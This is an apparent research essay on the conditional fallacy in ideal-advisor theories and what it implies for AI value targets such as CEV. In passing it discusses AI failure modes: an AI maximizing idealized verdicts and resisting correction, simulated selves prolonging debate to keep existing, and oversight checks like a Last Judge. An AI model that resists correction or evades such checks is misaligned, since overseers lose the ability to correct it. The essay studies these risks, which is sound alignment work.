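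A target defined by what people would conclude can have this result if idealized people's conclusions also settle questions of fact. Suppose an AI is considering an irreversible step, and its rule is to go ahead only when humanity has thought the matter through. To check, it works out what people would conclude after ideal deliberation. They would conclude that humanity has thought the matter through, which would be true in their hypothetical situation. The AI then goes ahead, although actual people have barely begun to discuss the step.

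This argument is harder to make against targets defined by what people would want. Applied to ideal conditions, such a definition implies that it is good for conditions to be ideal if and only if people would, under ideal conditions, want them to be ideal. The derivation then stops at step 3, because if conditions are ideal, it is trivially true that they are ideal but not trivially good. A critic would have to add the premise that ideal conditions are good whenever they hold. Even then, she could conclude only that it would be good for people to be in ideal conditions, which many supporters of CEV presumably already believe.

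A different statement makes the case stronger. Brogaard and Salerno show that the derivation doesn't need the same statement in both places, as long as the ideal conditions guarantee the truth of the statement under discussion. Consider "the AI should carry out people's decisions without checking them". A supporter of CEV might well accept this for people who are already idealized, since their judgment is the standard she wants the AI to meet. The ideal conditions then guarantee that the statement is true, and by the definition, idealized people would want or conclude it. The same definition then makes the statement true of us, so the AI should carry out our decisions without checking them, even though distrust of those decisions was the reason for idealizing.

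This version applies to what idealized people would want as well as to what they would conclude, but it relies on an extra premise about how an AI should treat them. Plantinga's version needs no premise about value, so it is the more direct threat where it applies. A designer can limit that threat by asking the idealized people only about values and letting the AI establish facts by observation. Christiano's formalization already does something like this, since the virtual person reports a utility function and doesn't describe the world. The restriction is less reliable where fact and value mix, as in the question of whether people have thought about something *properly*.

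One response from philosophers who define truth by ideal belief is to give each statement its own ideal conditions, so that the best conditions for studying chemistry needn't be the best for judging whether those conditions hold. This blocks step 2, which relies on one set of conditions for everything. Brogaard and Salerno reply with the statement "conditions are ideal for determining whether some statement is true". If conditions are ideal for determining whether this statement is true, then they are ideal for some statement, so the statement is true. The derivation then works again, and because ideal conditions include an inquirer, it implies that every possible universe contains inquirers. The AI proposals could hardly use this response anyway, since CEV and Christiano's formalization each describe a single process for answering every question.

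The inference in step 5 can also be challenged, as Moretti does in *Brogaard and Salerno on antirealism and the conditional fallacy*. If ideal conditions are impossible, then "whenever conditions are ideal, people believe it" is true only because conditions are never ideal, so it doesn't show what people would believe if conditions were ideal. Moretti's example is Katie squaring the circle. This is impossible, yet it still seems false that if she did it, we would not be surprised.

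In *Antirealism and the conditional fallacy*, Girard and Moretti identify what the derivation assumes about possibility. "Necessarily" covers every situation that is possible relative to ours, and "were Q true" refers to the situations most like ours in which Q is true. Step 5 assumes that those similar situations are themselves possible relative to ours. Girard and Moretti call this assumption relation containment and prove that arguments of this form are invalid without it.

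Suppose that the nearest situation with ideal conditions is not possible relative to ours, and that people in it don't believe that conditions are ideal. Then it is false that people would believe Q, were Q true. Q is also false in our situation, so the definition gives the right answer here. It fails in that other situation, but this doesn't count against it, because "necessarily" covers only situations that are possible relative to ours.

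Step 7 needs the stronger assumption that whatever we can consider from a possible situation is also possible relative to ours. Girard and Moretti cast doubt on it with Nathan Salmon's example of a table. The table could have come from wood one millimetre further down the same tree trunk, and if it had, it could have come from wood a millimetre further still. After a thousand such steps the wood is a metre away, and a table made from it would seem to be a different table. So a chain of small possibilities can lead to something that isn't possible from where it started. Girard and Moretti don't endorse this argument and say only that someone who defines truth by belief is free to use it.

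These replies may help a philosopher who thinks of ideal inquiry as a limit that nobody could reach, but they help an AI designer much less. Three hundred years of debate among well-informed people is strange but possible, and the AI is supposed to be able to predict how it would turn out. If the idealized situation is possible relative to ours, step 5 is sound. The critic can then stop at step 6, because she is worried about an AI that treats our actual conditions as ideal and doesn't need to show that they are necessarily ideal.

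Girard and Moretti consider a similar rejoinder and answer that defenders needn't grant that there are statements of the required kind. But it is hard to deny that "humanity has debated this for three hundred years" is such a statement, since it is false, possible and bound to be true after such a debate. A modest idealization is safer in the cinema example, but here it rules out this defence, which is available only if the idealization is impossible.

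### When everyone is idealized together

Suikkanen objects to Southwood's view that perfect deliberators would leave a rule against coercion out of their common code. This objection bears on CEV because CEV also improves everyone at once. If only one woman in a town of a thousand became perfectly reasonable, she would still want a rule against bullying, because the other 999 could bully her, but if everyone in the town became perfectly reasonable, nobody would need the rule. CEV's condition that people have "grown up farther together" is supposed to make them kinder to one another, and the more it does so, the less they would need rules to protect them from each other.

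CEV is based on wishes that cohere, so it doesn't strictly require people to agree on a code. But someone must wish for protection before that wish can cohere with anyone else's. Idealized people who didn't need the protection might still want it for us, if they were thinking about us.

That is harder to arrange with hypothetical agreements. A single idealized adviser can want something for her actual self, but perfect deliberators can agree only on how they themselves will live, so they can't agree to live by a code on our behalf. Suikkanen reports that Southwood first rejected the advice form for this reason, then tried having the deliberators decide how to live if they were in our circumstances, much as I might decide to buy a house if I win the lottery.

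This gives the right result about coercion but the wrong one about charity. In our circumstances, most affluent people give little to relieve extreme poverty. Southwood thinks the deliberators would also agree to give little in such a world, while Suikkanen thinks they would agree to give a great deal. The theory then applies the same rule to the deliberators in their own world, where everybody gives and a moderate amount from each would be enough, so it requires them to give either too little or too much.

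The revised view fails as a theory of right and wrong for everyone, but it could still be adequate as a goal for an AI. The AI has to deal with us and will never have to tell perfect deliberators how much to give, so some counterexamples that refute a philosophical definition don't rule out using it as an AI's goal.

Southwood also argued that rules express attitudes as well as steer behaviour. Even in a world without rape, people would want a rule against it, to convey something about the status of women and their right not to be attacked. Perfect deliberators might forbid coercion for a similar reason. Suikkanen asks whose attitudes such a rule would express. If they are ours, right and wrong depend on commitments we happen to have. If they are the deliberators', we need an independent reason to think the deliberators would want to express them. An AI trying to predict the deliberators'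 code would face the same difficulty, and might use its developers' values instead. Southwood has since returned to the advice form. In *Contractualism for Us As We Are*, he recommends a model of agreement that works like Michael Smith's model of advice, partly because it promises a straightforward solution to the fallacy.

The problem remains even if we drop the agreement. On T. M. Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject forbid it. On a common reading, we find those principles by imagining worlds in which everyone has adopted the same moral code, with a different code in each world, and comparing how heavily they burden individuals. This explains why coercion is wrong, because the worlds whose codes allow it contain victims.

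But Suikkanen describes Rick, who lies, cheats and steals but would like to be better. Rick sees a poster for a course that would teach him to be more virtuous, and surely he ought to take it. Yet in the worlds the theory compares, everyone has already internalized a moral code, so a rule telling people like Rick to take the course would never apply to anyone. Adding the rule would only make the code longer and slightly harder to learn, so the theory gives Rick no duty to take the course.

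Suikkanen's repair drops the assumption that everyone adopts the code. He adds to each code a set of rules for teaching it to the next generation and for dealing with those who don't learn it. More intensive teaching produces fewer thieves, but it takes effort and eventually interferes with freedom of conscience and freedom of speech. The code that faces the least serious objections will therefore probably leave some people unconvinced, and it will include rules that apply to Rick's case.

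For an AI, the equivalent would be to ask what rules people would want for a population that still contained liars, bullies and people with poor self-control. This would account for the need for protection, but the designers would have to decide how many such people to include. Suikkanen tries to avoid choosing that number directly by letting it depend on how much teaching each code requires. It isn't clear how anyone would work out the corresponding number for a humanity that had grown up farther together.

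### Two objections that are easy to confuse with this one

People who doubt CEV often say that reflection might not converge. Different people could reach different conclusions however long they thought, or the same person could reach different conclusions depending on which arguments she heard first. This worry is serious but separate from the conditional fallacy. In the example about working out an answer, the idealized people agree unanimously, and the AI still does the wrong thing. CEV responds to disagreement by leaving people alone where their wishes don't cohere, which doesn't help when the idealization itself causes everyone to share a wish. Conversely, people might never agree about questions such as abortion even if idealizing them had no side effects.

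Another common complaint is that there is no good reason to idealize. Critics ask why, if people's attitudes are what make things good, we should consult attitudes they don't have. They suspect that defenders idealize only to avoid the embarrassing answers their theory would otherwise give. This complaint would stand even if the idealized verdict were always right, whereas the conditional fallacy can affect someone who has excellent reasons to idealize. The bleach example gives a good reason to inform people before consulting their wishes, but in the cinema example, someone who acts on that reason goes wrong.

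## The reply that the hypothetical is an estimate, not a definition

A single counterexample refutes a definition, but an estimate can be good despite a few errors. Muehlhauser and Williamson use this distinction to defend "personal CEV", the extrapolation of one individual's wishes, which they think an AI might have to carry out before it could extrapolate humanity's. Philosophers who define a person's good by what an improved version of her would advise need their definition to give a plausible answer in every case. Personal CEV only has to help an AI find out what is good for her, to a "reasonable but not necessarily perfect level of accuracy". They draw this distinction before turning to other objections, but it applies equally well to the conditional fallacy.

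Thermometers have a similar fault. A cold thermometer placed in a thimble of hot tea cools the tea, so the reading is lower than the tea's temperature was before. Temperature therefore can't be defined as the reading a thermometer would give, but we can still use thermometers to estimate it.

The philosophers who developed these theories wanted more than a way to estimate a person's good. Rosati (1995), who calls them "Ideal Advisor" views, describes them as providing a standard of a person's good even if nobody can use that standard to make choices. Loeb (1995) finds two intuitions behind them, that a person's good must be connected with what could motivate her and that her motivations improve when she is fully informed. The second intuition is enough for someone who only wants an estimate, because she can treat informed wishes as a good guide without thinking that they make anything good.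 But the wishes must then be a guide to something that doesn't depend on them.

An estimate also sometimes has to be more definite than a definition. A commenter on the article pointed out that a theory of what a heap of sand is should be vague, because heaps are vague, but a procedure for finding things out needs to give a definite answer. A machine that has to act has to decide at least some hard cases, even if it may get some of them wrong.

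### What the AI would be estimating

In a comment on the article, Yudkowsky wrote that designers need a specification that a machine can compute or approximate. He compared their problem with writing a chess program. A philosophy student advises the programmer to make the program play "good moves", and explains that a good move is wise, well informed and won't later turn out to be bad. The programmer can't turn this into code. She needs something more like "a good move is one that leads, given the other player's moves, to a position that a computable test recognizes as a win". With enough computing power, she could then search every line and play perfect chess. Her actual program may be far from beating Garry Kasparov, but she now knows what it should approximate. Yudkowsky thinks extrapolation is attractive for the same reason. Giving a model of someone true beliefs and running it for longer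 sounds like something a computer could do.

A chess program of this kind can fail because it doesn't search far enough, which a faster computer would help with, or because its test for a win is wrong. If the test counted stalemate (a draw) as a win, a faster computer would only make the program better at reaching stalemate. The programmer can correct the test by consulting the rules of chess, but designers of an AI have no such rulebook for what is good for people.

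Let V be how good an action really is for people, H how idealized people would rate it, and E the AI's estimate of H. The AI's total error is then

E − V = (E − H) + (H − V)

Better prediction shrinks the first bracket, but the conditional fallacy concerns the second. In the earlier example, people value working out an answer at 10, but idealized people who already know the answer rate working it out at 2. An AI that mistakenly estimated the idealized rating at 3 would be 7 below the value people actually assign, while an AI that predicted the rating perfectly would be 8 below.

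Yudkowsky's 2004 essay mostly discusses the first bracket. He imagines an AI that is 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposition. He also writes that all he can do is take the reply he would give under CEV's conditions and "call it the right answer", which seems to rule out a second bracket. But later he asks what happens if the process "works as designed, but not as planned" and harms people, a question that makes sense only if the verdict can be wrong.

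Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* removes the second bracket by defining what is right as the result of extrapolating a person's present mind. People can still be wrong about what is right, much as they can miscount the apples on a table, and an AI could inform them by approximating the extrapolation. But the completed extrapolation can't be wrong. Anyone who accepts this theory therefore can't say that its verdict is only an estimate of what is right, and needs a different reply to the conditional fallacy.

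### Replacing beliefs and leaving values alone

Yudkowsky's comment also outlines how an AI might work out what someone would want. The AI builds a model that predicts her decisions. If she thinks the bleach is water, an accurate model predicts that she will drink it. The AI therefore tries to separate what she values for its own sake from what she believes about the world, then replaces her beliefs with its own and runs the model again. Because she wants water and the AI knows the glass contains bleach, the model now predicts that she would refuse it.

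This changes less than CEV's full list of improvements. Nobody in the model goes through three hundred years of debate, so nobody gets sick of it. In a further comment, Yudkowsky tries to stop later experiences from overriding a person's current values. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. He wants possible experiences judged by his current values.

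But the replacement may remove the wish to find something out. Suppose a woman is puzzling over the riddle "What gets wetter as it dries?" The AI knows that the answer is a towel and that she doesn't know this. If it copies all its beliefs into the model of her, the model will contain both "the answer is a towel" and "I don't know the answer". These beliefs conflict, so the designer has to change one of them.

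The designer could drop the second belief. The woman's values would stay the same, including the 8 she puts on discovery, but the model would have nothing left to discover, so it would rate working out the answer at 2 and being told it at 6. Alternatively, the designer could change the second belief so that the model believes *the woman*, rather than itself, doesn't know the answer. If the AI asks the model what would be best for her, it rates working out the answer at 10. Her values now apply to whole courses of events, including one in which she doesn't know the answer at first and solves the riddle herself. The AI's beliefs only help the model predict which course each action would lead to.

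Replacing beliefs therefore preserves her wish only if the modeled woman judges the real woman's situation and not her own. Yudkowsky suggests something close to this when he answers Sobel's worry that an improved self might think the ordinary one better off dead. He would give the improved self an accurate model of the original person, so that it could predict how that person would really feel. This could also solve the problem with the riddle, but by changing the question the AI has to answer, not by calling the answer an estimate.

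The AI must also tell values from beliefs, and Yudkowsky concedes that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy. For example, losses typically hurt people about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please them, and experimenters can exploit this to produce circular preferences. The AI would have to make people's values consistent before it could use them. Curiosity could be especially hard to classify. It might be a lasting value placed on discovery, or an urge that comes from not knowing something and stops once the person knows it. If the AI treats curiosity as such an urge, it may see no loss when the new beliefs make the curiosity disappear.

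### A parliament of possible selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson's model of personal CEV is based on Bostrom's idea of a parliament. An AI would simulate many versions of one person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some would form a parliament to vote on her choices and trade with each other. A member who cared a lot about her friendships and little about her career could compromise on the career in return for support on the friendships.

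Muehlhauser and Williamson use the parliamentary model to answer Sobel's objections that a person's improved selves would disagree, and that no single self could live all her possible lives and compare them fairly. A parliament has a way to settle disagreements, and none of its members has to live more than one life. But Muehlhauser and Williamson don't test the model against the conditional fallacy. They use the cinema example only near the start of their article, to explain why some philosophers ask what an ideal self would advise.

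Voting wouldn't help with the riddle. If every member knows the answer, each rates being told it 4 points higher than working it out, so they have nothing to trade. Members who didn't know the answer would prefer working it out by the same 4 points, so if votes were weighted by strength of preference, more than half the members would have to be ignorant of the answer to change the result. The designers would then have to give most members less information, and they could withhold information without a parliament.

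A parliament could also have side effects. One commenter worried that members might prolong the debate to prolong their own existence, or steer the actual person towards becoming like them. A member wants a long debate only because her simulation will end when the debate does, a reason the actual person doesn't have. Muehlhauser and Williamson add that the choice of members could matter a great deal. If most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad".

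They say they would consider themselves better informed about what they value if they knew how their own parliaments had voted. This is easy to accept, because a person can think about the result before acting on it. If her parliament had voted for her to be told the answer to every riddle, she could ignore that part of the result because the members already knew the answers.

### When nothing corrects the estimate

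An AI that simply does whatever the parliament favours can't make this correction, because it chooses the action with the highest H and its calculation doesn't include V. Since nothing can correct the estimate, it functions as a definition, and the AI would behave the same way if its designers believed that H was what made actions good.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine an unstoppable genie that asks someone for a set of moral principles and then enforces them throughout the universe until the end of time. The genie would enforce the principles rigidly even if the person had offered them only as a rough guide. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend ideal preference theories as a promising approach to machine ethics, but the genie would enforce those just as rigidly.

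The reply still has some force. An estimate with only rare and minor errors might be good enough, although a powerful optimizer could magnify even rare errors. Muehlhauser and Williamson also want personal CEV to help an initial AI decide what sort of superintelligence to create, so a mistake about riddles need not be permanent. But the initial AI would rely on the wishes of idealized people, and if those wishes left out cooling-off periods, the superintelligence might too.

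We can find out whether an AI treats the verdict as an estimate by supposing that it knows H exactly and asking whether any further evidence would change what it does. Further evidence could still matter a great deal if H is only evidence about V, but not if H defines what is good.

Suppose the AI knows that idealized people rate working out the riddle at 2. It thinks there is a 50% chance that this is the true value for the woman, and a 50% chance that the true value is 10 and the idealized people rate it too low because they know the answer. The expected value of working it out is 6, the same as for being told the answer. The AI offers to tell her the answer, and she refuses. If people refuse 90% of the time when the true value is 10 and 20% of the time when it is 2, the probability that it is 10 rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. The expected value of working out the answer rises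 to about 8.5, so the AI lets her work it out.

In Christiano's formalization, what people say is also evidence, but only about the utility function that the virtual person would report. Once the AI knew that function, nothing people said could lead it to conclude that the function was wrong.

### What could serve as an independent check

The AI needs evidence about V that doesn't depend on the same idealization. CEV has what Yudkowsky calls an escape hatch. The AI replaces itself or shuts down if people's idealized selves wouldn't want it to carry out their extrapolated volitions. But the idealized people decide whether to use the escape hatch, and they see nothing wrong with telling everyone the answers to riddles. Arbital suggests another check, in which the idealized selves of the people who contributed to the project vote yes or no on humanity's CEV. This might stop a selfish majority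 from doing something terrible, as intended, but it wouldn't help with the riddle, because the contributors' idealized selves would know the answer too.

Evidence from actual people is more independent. Yudkowsky's Last Judge would be an actual person. Arbital describes a version in which the judge sits in a room with explosives that go off if the verdict is no, so that the programmers learn only the verdict. A single yes or no about the whole future might prevent a catastrophe, but it is a poor way to notice a missing cooling-off period. The judge might also reject a good future, as Yudkowsky feared, but Arbital points out that refusing to look is dangerous too, because an unnoticed technical mistake could turn the world into paperclips.

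A check on smaller decisions could be more useful. Yudkowsky thinks that when one person is helping another, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should settle the matter. He doesn't apply this rule to a powerful AI, since he wouldn't want a genie to grant Fred a disastrous wish just because Fred insisted. But the rule works well for the riddle. The AI can tell the woman that it knows the answer and let her decide whether to hear it. With the bleach, the AI has to tell her what is in the glass. A good check would therefore reveal facts that correct a mistake and withhold facts that would spoil something she values. It isn't obvious what general rule an AI could use to distinguish the two.

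A commenter on *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post about Sobel's attack on theories of this kind, suggests trying to explain why people's desires change as they learn more. The explanation might involve things like fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy. If it were good enough, we could consult it directly instead of asking what informed people would want. For example, if informed people lose interest in a riddle because they have nothing left to discover, we can infer that someone who doesn't know the answer still has something to gain. Similarly, someone who knows how much heat a thermometer absorbs can correct its reading. Such an explanation would be a partial theory of what is good for people, and designers turned to idealization to avoid having to write a theory like that. But a theory that only catches some of the errors in informed people's verdicts could be much less complete than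 one that replaces those verdicts.

The AI must also have no reason to resist correction. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that an agent's existing values affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the learning process. An AI that already maximizes H might therefore resist a check that would make it act on anything else. Armstrong says the problem can be fully solved for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, though he warns that this condition may be too restrictive. The AI that was unsure whether working out the riddle was worth 2 or 10 is a simple example. But if an AI is unsure only about what idealized people would say, it could accept every correction to its predictions and still tell the woman the answer.

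## Asking the idealized person for advice

Even an AI that perfectly predicts idealized people's wishes can go wrong if it considers only what they want for themselves. The obvious remedy is to consider what they want for us. For example, someone who already knows when a film starts doesn't need the timetable, but she can tell a friend to check it.

Railton built this change into his theory of a person's good. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a post on a philosophy blog, quotes the passage from his 1986 article "Moral Realism". Railton starts with an actual person, A, and turns him into A+ by giving him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full information about his mind, body, history and circumstances. Railton identifies A's good with what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances, rather than with what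 A+ wants for himself.

Smith (1995), in *Internal Reasons*, made the same change to a theory of reasons for action. Suppose that A+ is a fully informed and fully rational version of A. Following Southwood, we can write the simpler theory and Smith's replacement like this:

- *Example form:* A ought to do X if and only if A+ would want A+ to do X.
- *Advice form:* A ought to do X if and only if A+ would want A to do X.

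In the squash case, the furious A should cross the court under the example form, because a calm A+ would want to. But A+ knows that A would hit his opponent, so he wants A to leave the court and calm down, which is what A should do under the advice form.

Smith (2024) gives a less violent case in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*. A man wants only pleasure and freedom from pain. An apple would give him more pleasure in the long run than a chocolate, but resisting the chocolate would be painful. Smith gives no numbers, but suppose the apple would give him 10 units of pleasure, the chocolate 7, and resisting the chocolate 5 units of pain. His ideal self feels no temptation, so he eats the apple and gets 10. If the actual man followed this example, he would get only 10 − 5 = 5. An advisor who counted the pain of resisting would tell him to eat the chocolate.

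The advice form also gives the right answer when an AI has to choose between telling people something and letting them work it out. In the earlier example, idealized people rate working it out at only 2 for themselves, because they have nothing left to discover. But if the AI asks them to rate the options for actual people, they should include the pleasure of discovery:

| | For idealized people themselves | For actual people |
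|---|---|---|
| Working out the answer | 2 | 10 |
| Being told the answer | 6 | 6 |

The idealized people would therefore want the AI to let actual people work it out. For the same reason, people with perfect self-control could recommend a cooling-off period for those of us who sign loan agreements in a hurry.

Dever, Bonevac and Sosa's logical result doesn't rule out the advice form, because it applies to definitions in which the hypothetical response is only about the hypothetical situation. The advisor's wish is about the actual person. The advice form also seems to handle the case of Emma's pill. A version of Emma who could reason soundly would never take the pill herself, but she could want the actual Emma to take it because it would cure her.

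The wording of the question to the advisor still matters. The blog post describes a man, A, who would rather die than become less intelligent than he was before. A+ shares this preference, and Railton's definition depends on what A+ would want if he were in A's condition. For A+, that would mean losing most of his intelligence, so he would want to die. But A hasn't lost any intelligence, so it would be absurd to conclude that death is good for him.

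The post discusses two repairs. The first, which it credits to Liz Harman, keeps A's desire about A, so that A+ wants only to be no less intelligent than A. The second asks A+ what he wants supposing that he is, and always has been, in A's condition. He can then use what he knows about the world, as long as he doesn't assume that he would know it in A's place. For instance, if he knows that a subject is fascinating, he can conclude that someone who has never heard of it should take a course in it.

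### Reasons that information destroys

David Sobel calls a reason *fragile* if A has it and A+ lacks it. A person's reason to look up film times is fragile, because it disappears once she knows them. Robertson discusses Sobel's example of a food with a singular taste, which people are glad to have tried once but never want to taste again. A has a reason to eat it because he has never tried it. Sobel imagines that A+ has tried it, so A+ has no reason to eat it. The example form misses A's reason, but A+ can still recommend the food to him.

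Sobel suggests that some reasons might even be *superfragile*, meaning that nobody can have the reason and be motivated by it at the same time. The food might be an example if people can appreciate what is good about tasting it only after they have tasted it, when they no longer want to taste it.

Sobel uses these cases against Williams's view that a person has a reason to do something only if sound reasoning from her existing motives could lead her to do it. He argues that if advisors determine what reasons people have, there may be no single version of the person who both has the reason and would be motivated by it.

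Robertson replies that fragile reasons don't refute Williams. Suppose A's ignorance gives him a reason to go to the library. A+ isn't ignorant, so he has no such reason. But A can notice his own ignorance and go to the library because of it, which is all Williams requires. Similarly, A's reason to try the food is that it has a singular taste he has never experienced. He can know this without having tasted it, and it can motivate him.

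Her reply about superfragile reasons is a point of logic. Let P be "this consideration gives A a reason to act" and Q be "A acts because of this consideration". The two claims are then:

- *Williams:* if P is true, then Q is possible.
- *Sobel:* it is impossible for P and Q to be true together.

These are compatible, just as someone who is sitting down could be standing up, even though she can't do both at once. A superfragile reason would refute Williams only if there were no possible situation in which A acted on it.

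People might still be unable to appreciate the value of some things in advance. Robertson recalls Harry Frankfurt's suggestion that perhaps only someone who raises a child can see that the experience is valuable. She is sympathetic but thinks this isn't strictly true. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, agrees that experience can teach people to value things, but points out that a trusted friend might have convinced them beforehand.

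Robertson also asks why an ideal advisor has to be fully informed. It may be enough for the advisor to recognize that A is ignorant, even if the advisor is ignorant too. A friend who doesn't know the film times either can still tell someone to look them up. Similarly, an AI could consult a model of people who know that a question is unanswered and how much they would enjoy answering it, but don't know the answer. These people would have less need to imagine what ignorance is like. But they could give worse advice, because a person who has never tasted the unusual food might not know that it is worth trying.

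### Advice that motivates nobody

Smith offered his theory as a form of internalism, the view that a person's reasons must be connected with what could motivate her. In *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, Johnson (1997) argues that Smith can't define reasons by advice and also keep internalism. In the squash example, A+ is calm and has no wish to leave the court, and A may be too angry to want to leave. A could therefore have a reason to leave that motivates neither of them. Johnson argues that if Smith accepts this, his theory still connects reasons with advice but is no longer a form of internalism, and if he restores the connection with motivation, the theory turns back into the example form.

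Johnson thinks the example form can still accommodate Smith's cases. Tubert explains why it can't do so by asking what a rational A would do if he were as angry as the actual A. If the circumstances include A's failure to reason soundly, nobody who reasons soundly could be in them. A separate advisor avoids this difficulty because she can reason soundly about someone who doesn't.

Sobel agrees with Johnson that the advice model and internalism conflict, but he keeps the advice model and rejects internalism. Tubert tries to keep both by limiting what the advisor may change. Her advisor reasons soundly but has to take as given the actual person's abilities and any of his desires that don't depend on other desires.

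Tubert calls a desire "unmotivated" if it doesn't rest on any further desire. Suppose a person wants to take the number 5 bus only because she wants to go to the beach and thinks the bus goes there. If the bus goes somewhere else, the advisor can ignore her wish to take it. But if her wish to go to the beach is unmotivated, the advisor has to work with it. On Tubert's account, advice therefore always starts from something the person already wants. That desire could motivate her even if she doesn't act on it, perhaps because she doesn't know which bus to take.

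This answers Johnson if the distinction between the two kinds of desire is clear enough. But it also limits the advice to what the person can recognize and act on. Tubert accepts this limit, and finds support in Williams's remark that "I cannot" puts a stop to advice, meaning that we don't advise people to do what they can't.

The lost connection with motivation matters less for an AI's goal than for a theory of reasons, which should explain how a person could act for the reasons she has. An AI can act on advice that motivates no human being. If idealized people want it to repair a dam, it can do so even if no actual person is interested in repairing it. A designer can therefore keep the advice form without settling whether it counts as internalism.

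The connection may still matter for another reason. An AI that acted on wishes entirely foreign to people's present motives might make a world they found alien, even if it prevented some disasters. Yudkowsky's "distance" measure, which gives less weight to wishes that would be hard to explain to a person's present self, is partly a safeguard against this. It restores some of the connection without requiring that all advice be able to motivate someone.

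In *Good advice and rational action*, Wiland (2000) objects that Smith misunderstands how people take advice. People don't know what their fully rational selves would tell them, so they take advice only from other people. He concludes that anyone who takes advice seriously should move towards some version of externalism, the view that reasons needn't depend on a person's own motives.

An AI might be able to predict what someone's rational self would say, but she would have to decide whether to believe the AI's report about an advisor she can never meet. With a human advisor, she can ask questions and see how earlier advice turned out. She could question the AI too, but she has no independent way to check whether it has described her rational self correctly. Calling the rational self's wishes "your own advice" therefore gives her little reason to trust them, though they may still be a good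 standard.

Wiland has also pointed out that advisors don't always recommend what they want to happen. In his example, a therapist tells a couple to abstain from sex to get them to have more of it. Tubert replies that this is treatment rather than advice, because the therapist is manipulating the couple's behaviour and isn't addressing their reason. She counts only desires that an advisor would express in sincere advice.

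An AI that took the therapist's recommendation as its goal might keep the couple apart. The AI's goal should therefore depend on what the advisors want to happen. If the advisors knew that an AI would act on their answers, designers would need some way to find out what they want. For example, an advisor who expected the AI to overreact might deliberately understate what she wanted.

### An advisor who doesn't care about us

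So far, the advisor has wanted the actual person to do well. But the process that produces the advisor also determines what she cares about. If it makes her indifferent to her original self, or contemptuous of her, the advice she gives the AI will reflect that attitude.

Sobel's "better off dead" objection is a test of this. It is the last of four that Muehlhauser and Williamson describe. The other three concern whether an ideal advisor could reach a reliable judgment at all:

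- A person's outlook changes over time, so her idealized selves at different times could disagree.
- Suppose that someone has to live a life in order to judge it, and that living one life would bias her about another. She could live many lives in turn, forgetting each before the next, and then recover all the memories. But remembering a life from a very different outlook may not be enough to judge it fairly.
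- Recovering all those memories at once might drive her insane.

The final objection applies even to an advisor who is sane and has no trouble making up her mind. She is used to an extraordinarily good life, so she may see her ordinary self as we might see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that death can sometimes be good for someone. The worry is that the advisor's elevated position biases her against an ordinary life.

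Suppose an ordinary life is worth 10 to the person living it, the advisor's life is worth 100, and death is worth 0. The ordinary person has something to live for, because 10 is more than 0. But if the advisor judges the ordinary life only by how far it falls short of hers, she rates it at 10 − 100 = −90. If she still rates death at 0, she will recommend death.

Yudkowsky's remedy, an accurate model of the original person, would help if the advisor had wrongly assumed that ordinary people feel the loss of abilities they never had. It wouldn't help if she knew exactly how they felt and still thought their lives too poor to be worth continuing. Muehlhauser and Williamson doubt that a parliament of possible selves would answer the objection either, because its members could all share the same bias.

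An advisor's indifference can be harder to notice than her contempt. Let c be how much she cares about the actual person, and suppose she rates his working out an answer at 10c and his being told it at 6c. If nothing else influences her, she will recommend working it out whenever c is above zero. But if she finds it tedious to watch people struggle with puzzles, and this adds 1 to her rating for telling him, she will recommend working it out only if 10c is greater than 6c + 1, or c is greater than 0.25. An advisor who cares only a little may therefore give good advice until she has a small preference of her own.

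Rationality itself may not make the advisor care, because rational advisors could differ about how much actual people matter. In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, Smith argued that if there are moral facts, fully rational people would all come to want the same things for their own sake, but he now accepts that the argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each make their moral views as coherent as they can. One ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist. To say which of them reasoned from credible premises, Smith would have to assume which things are worth wanting, which is what he was trying to establish.

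Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent:

1. Agents are beings that can learn about the world and satisfy their desires in it, and some are better at this than others.
2. An ideal agent does what she has most reason to do, and would still do so if her circumstances were somewhat different.
3. She would be less reliable at this if she were willing to damage her own future abilities, or if other agents were willing to interfere with her.
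4. Ideal agents therefore want everyone to have the abilities they need to learn and to satisfy their desires, and they don't want to interfere with anyone's use of those abilities.

If this is right, a contemptuous or indifferent advisor isn't ideal. Killing someone because her life is limited would destroy the abilities that an ideal agent wants her to have. An ideal agent still has to balance her desires, so she might recommend death in some cases, but not merely because her own life is better.

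The fourth claim may not follow from the third, because a very powerful agent might be perfectly secure as long as everyone else respected her, whether or not she cared about them. Smith replies, in effect, that agents are ideal partly because they live among other ideal agents, so they must all have the same concern. Someone who thinks an agent could be ideal while dominating others won't accept this.

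Even if Smith is right, his conclusion is about ideal agents, and an AI that extrapolates actual people might not end up with ideal ones. If designers required the advisors to want everyone to be helped and left free from interference, they would be writing down some of the values they had hoped the advisors would supply. Requiring only that the advisors be benevolent has a similar problem, because it leaves open what a benevolent person would want for us.

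Tubert's version offers more protection than this. If a person wants to go on living, and this desire doesn't depend on any other, her advisor has to take it as given, even if the advisor finds her life unimpressive. Tubert also thinks that advisors need only reason well about the matter in question. This is partly a response to Rosati's worry that a fully rational version of someone could be so different that the advice might as well come from a stranger.

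But this protects bad basic desires as well as good ones. If someone is cruel and has never wanted to change, their advisor would have to take the cruelty as given. Yudkowsky's Fred is better off because he already wants to outgrow his hatred. This approach would also lose any new concern that people would acquire only by growing up farther together, although CEV was partly designed to capture such improvements.

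The blog post about Railton raises the same choice by asking why we should consult A+ if information can't change A's basic desires, since A's good could then simply be whatever would best satisfy them. Railton apparently told the writer that information could change A's basic desires. The writer objects with the example of a person who would somehow develop a basic desire to count blades of grass if they learned every fact about snails. This desire would be an odd side effect of learning, and it wouldn't make counting grass good for anyone.

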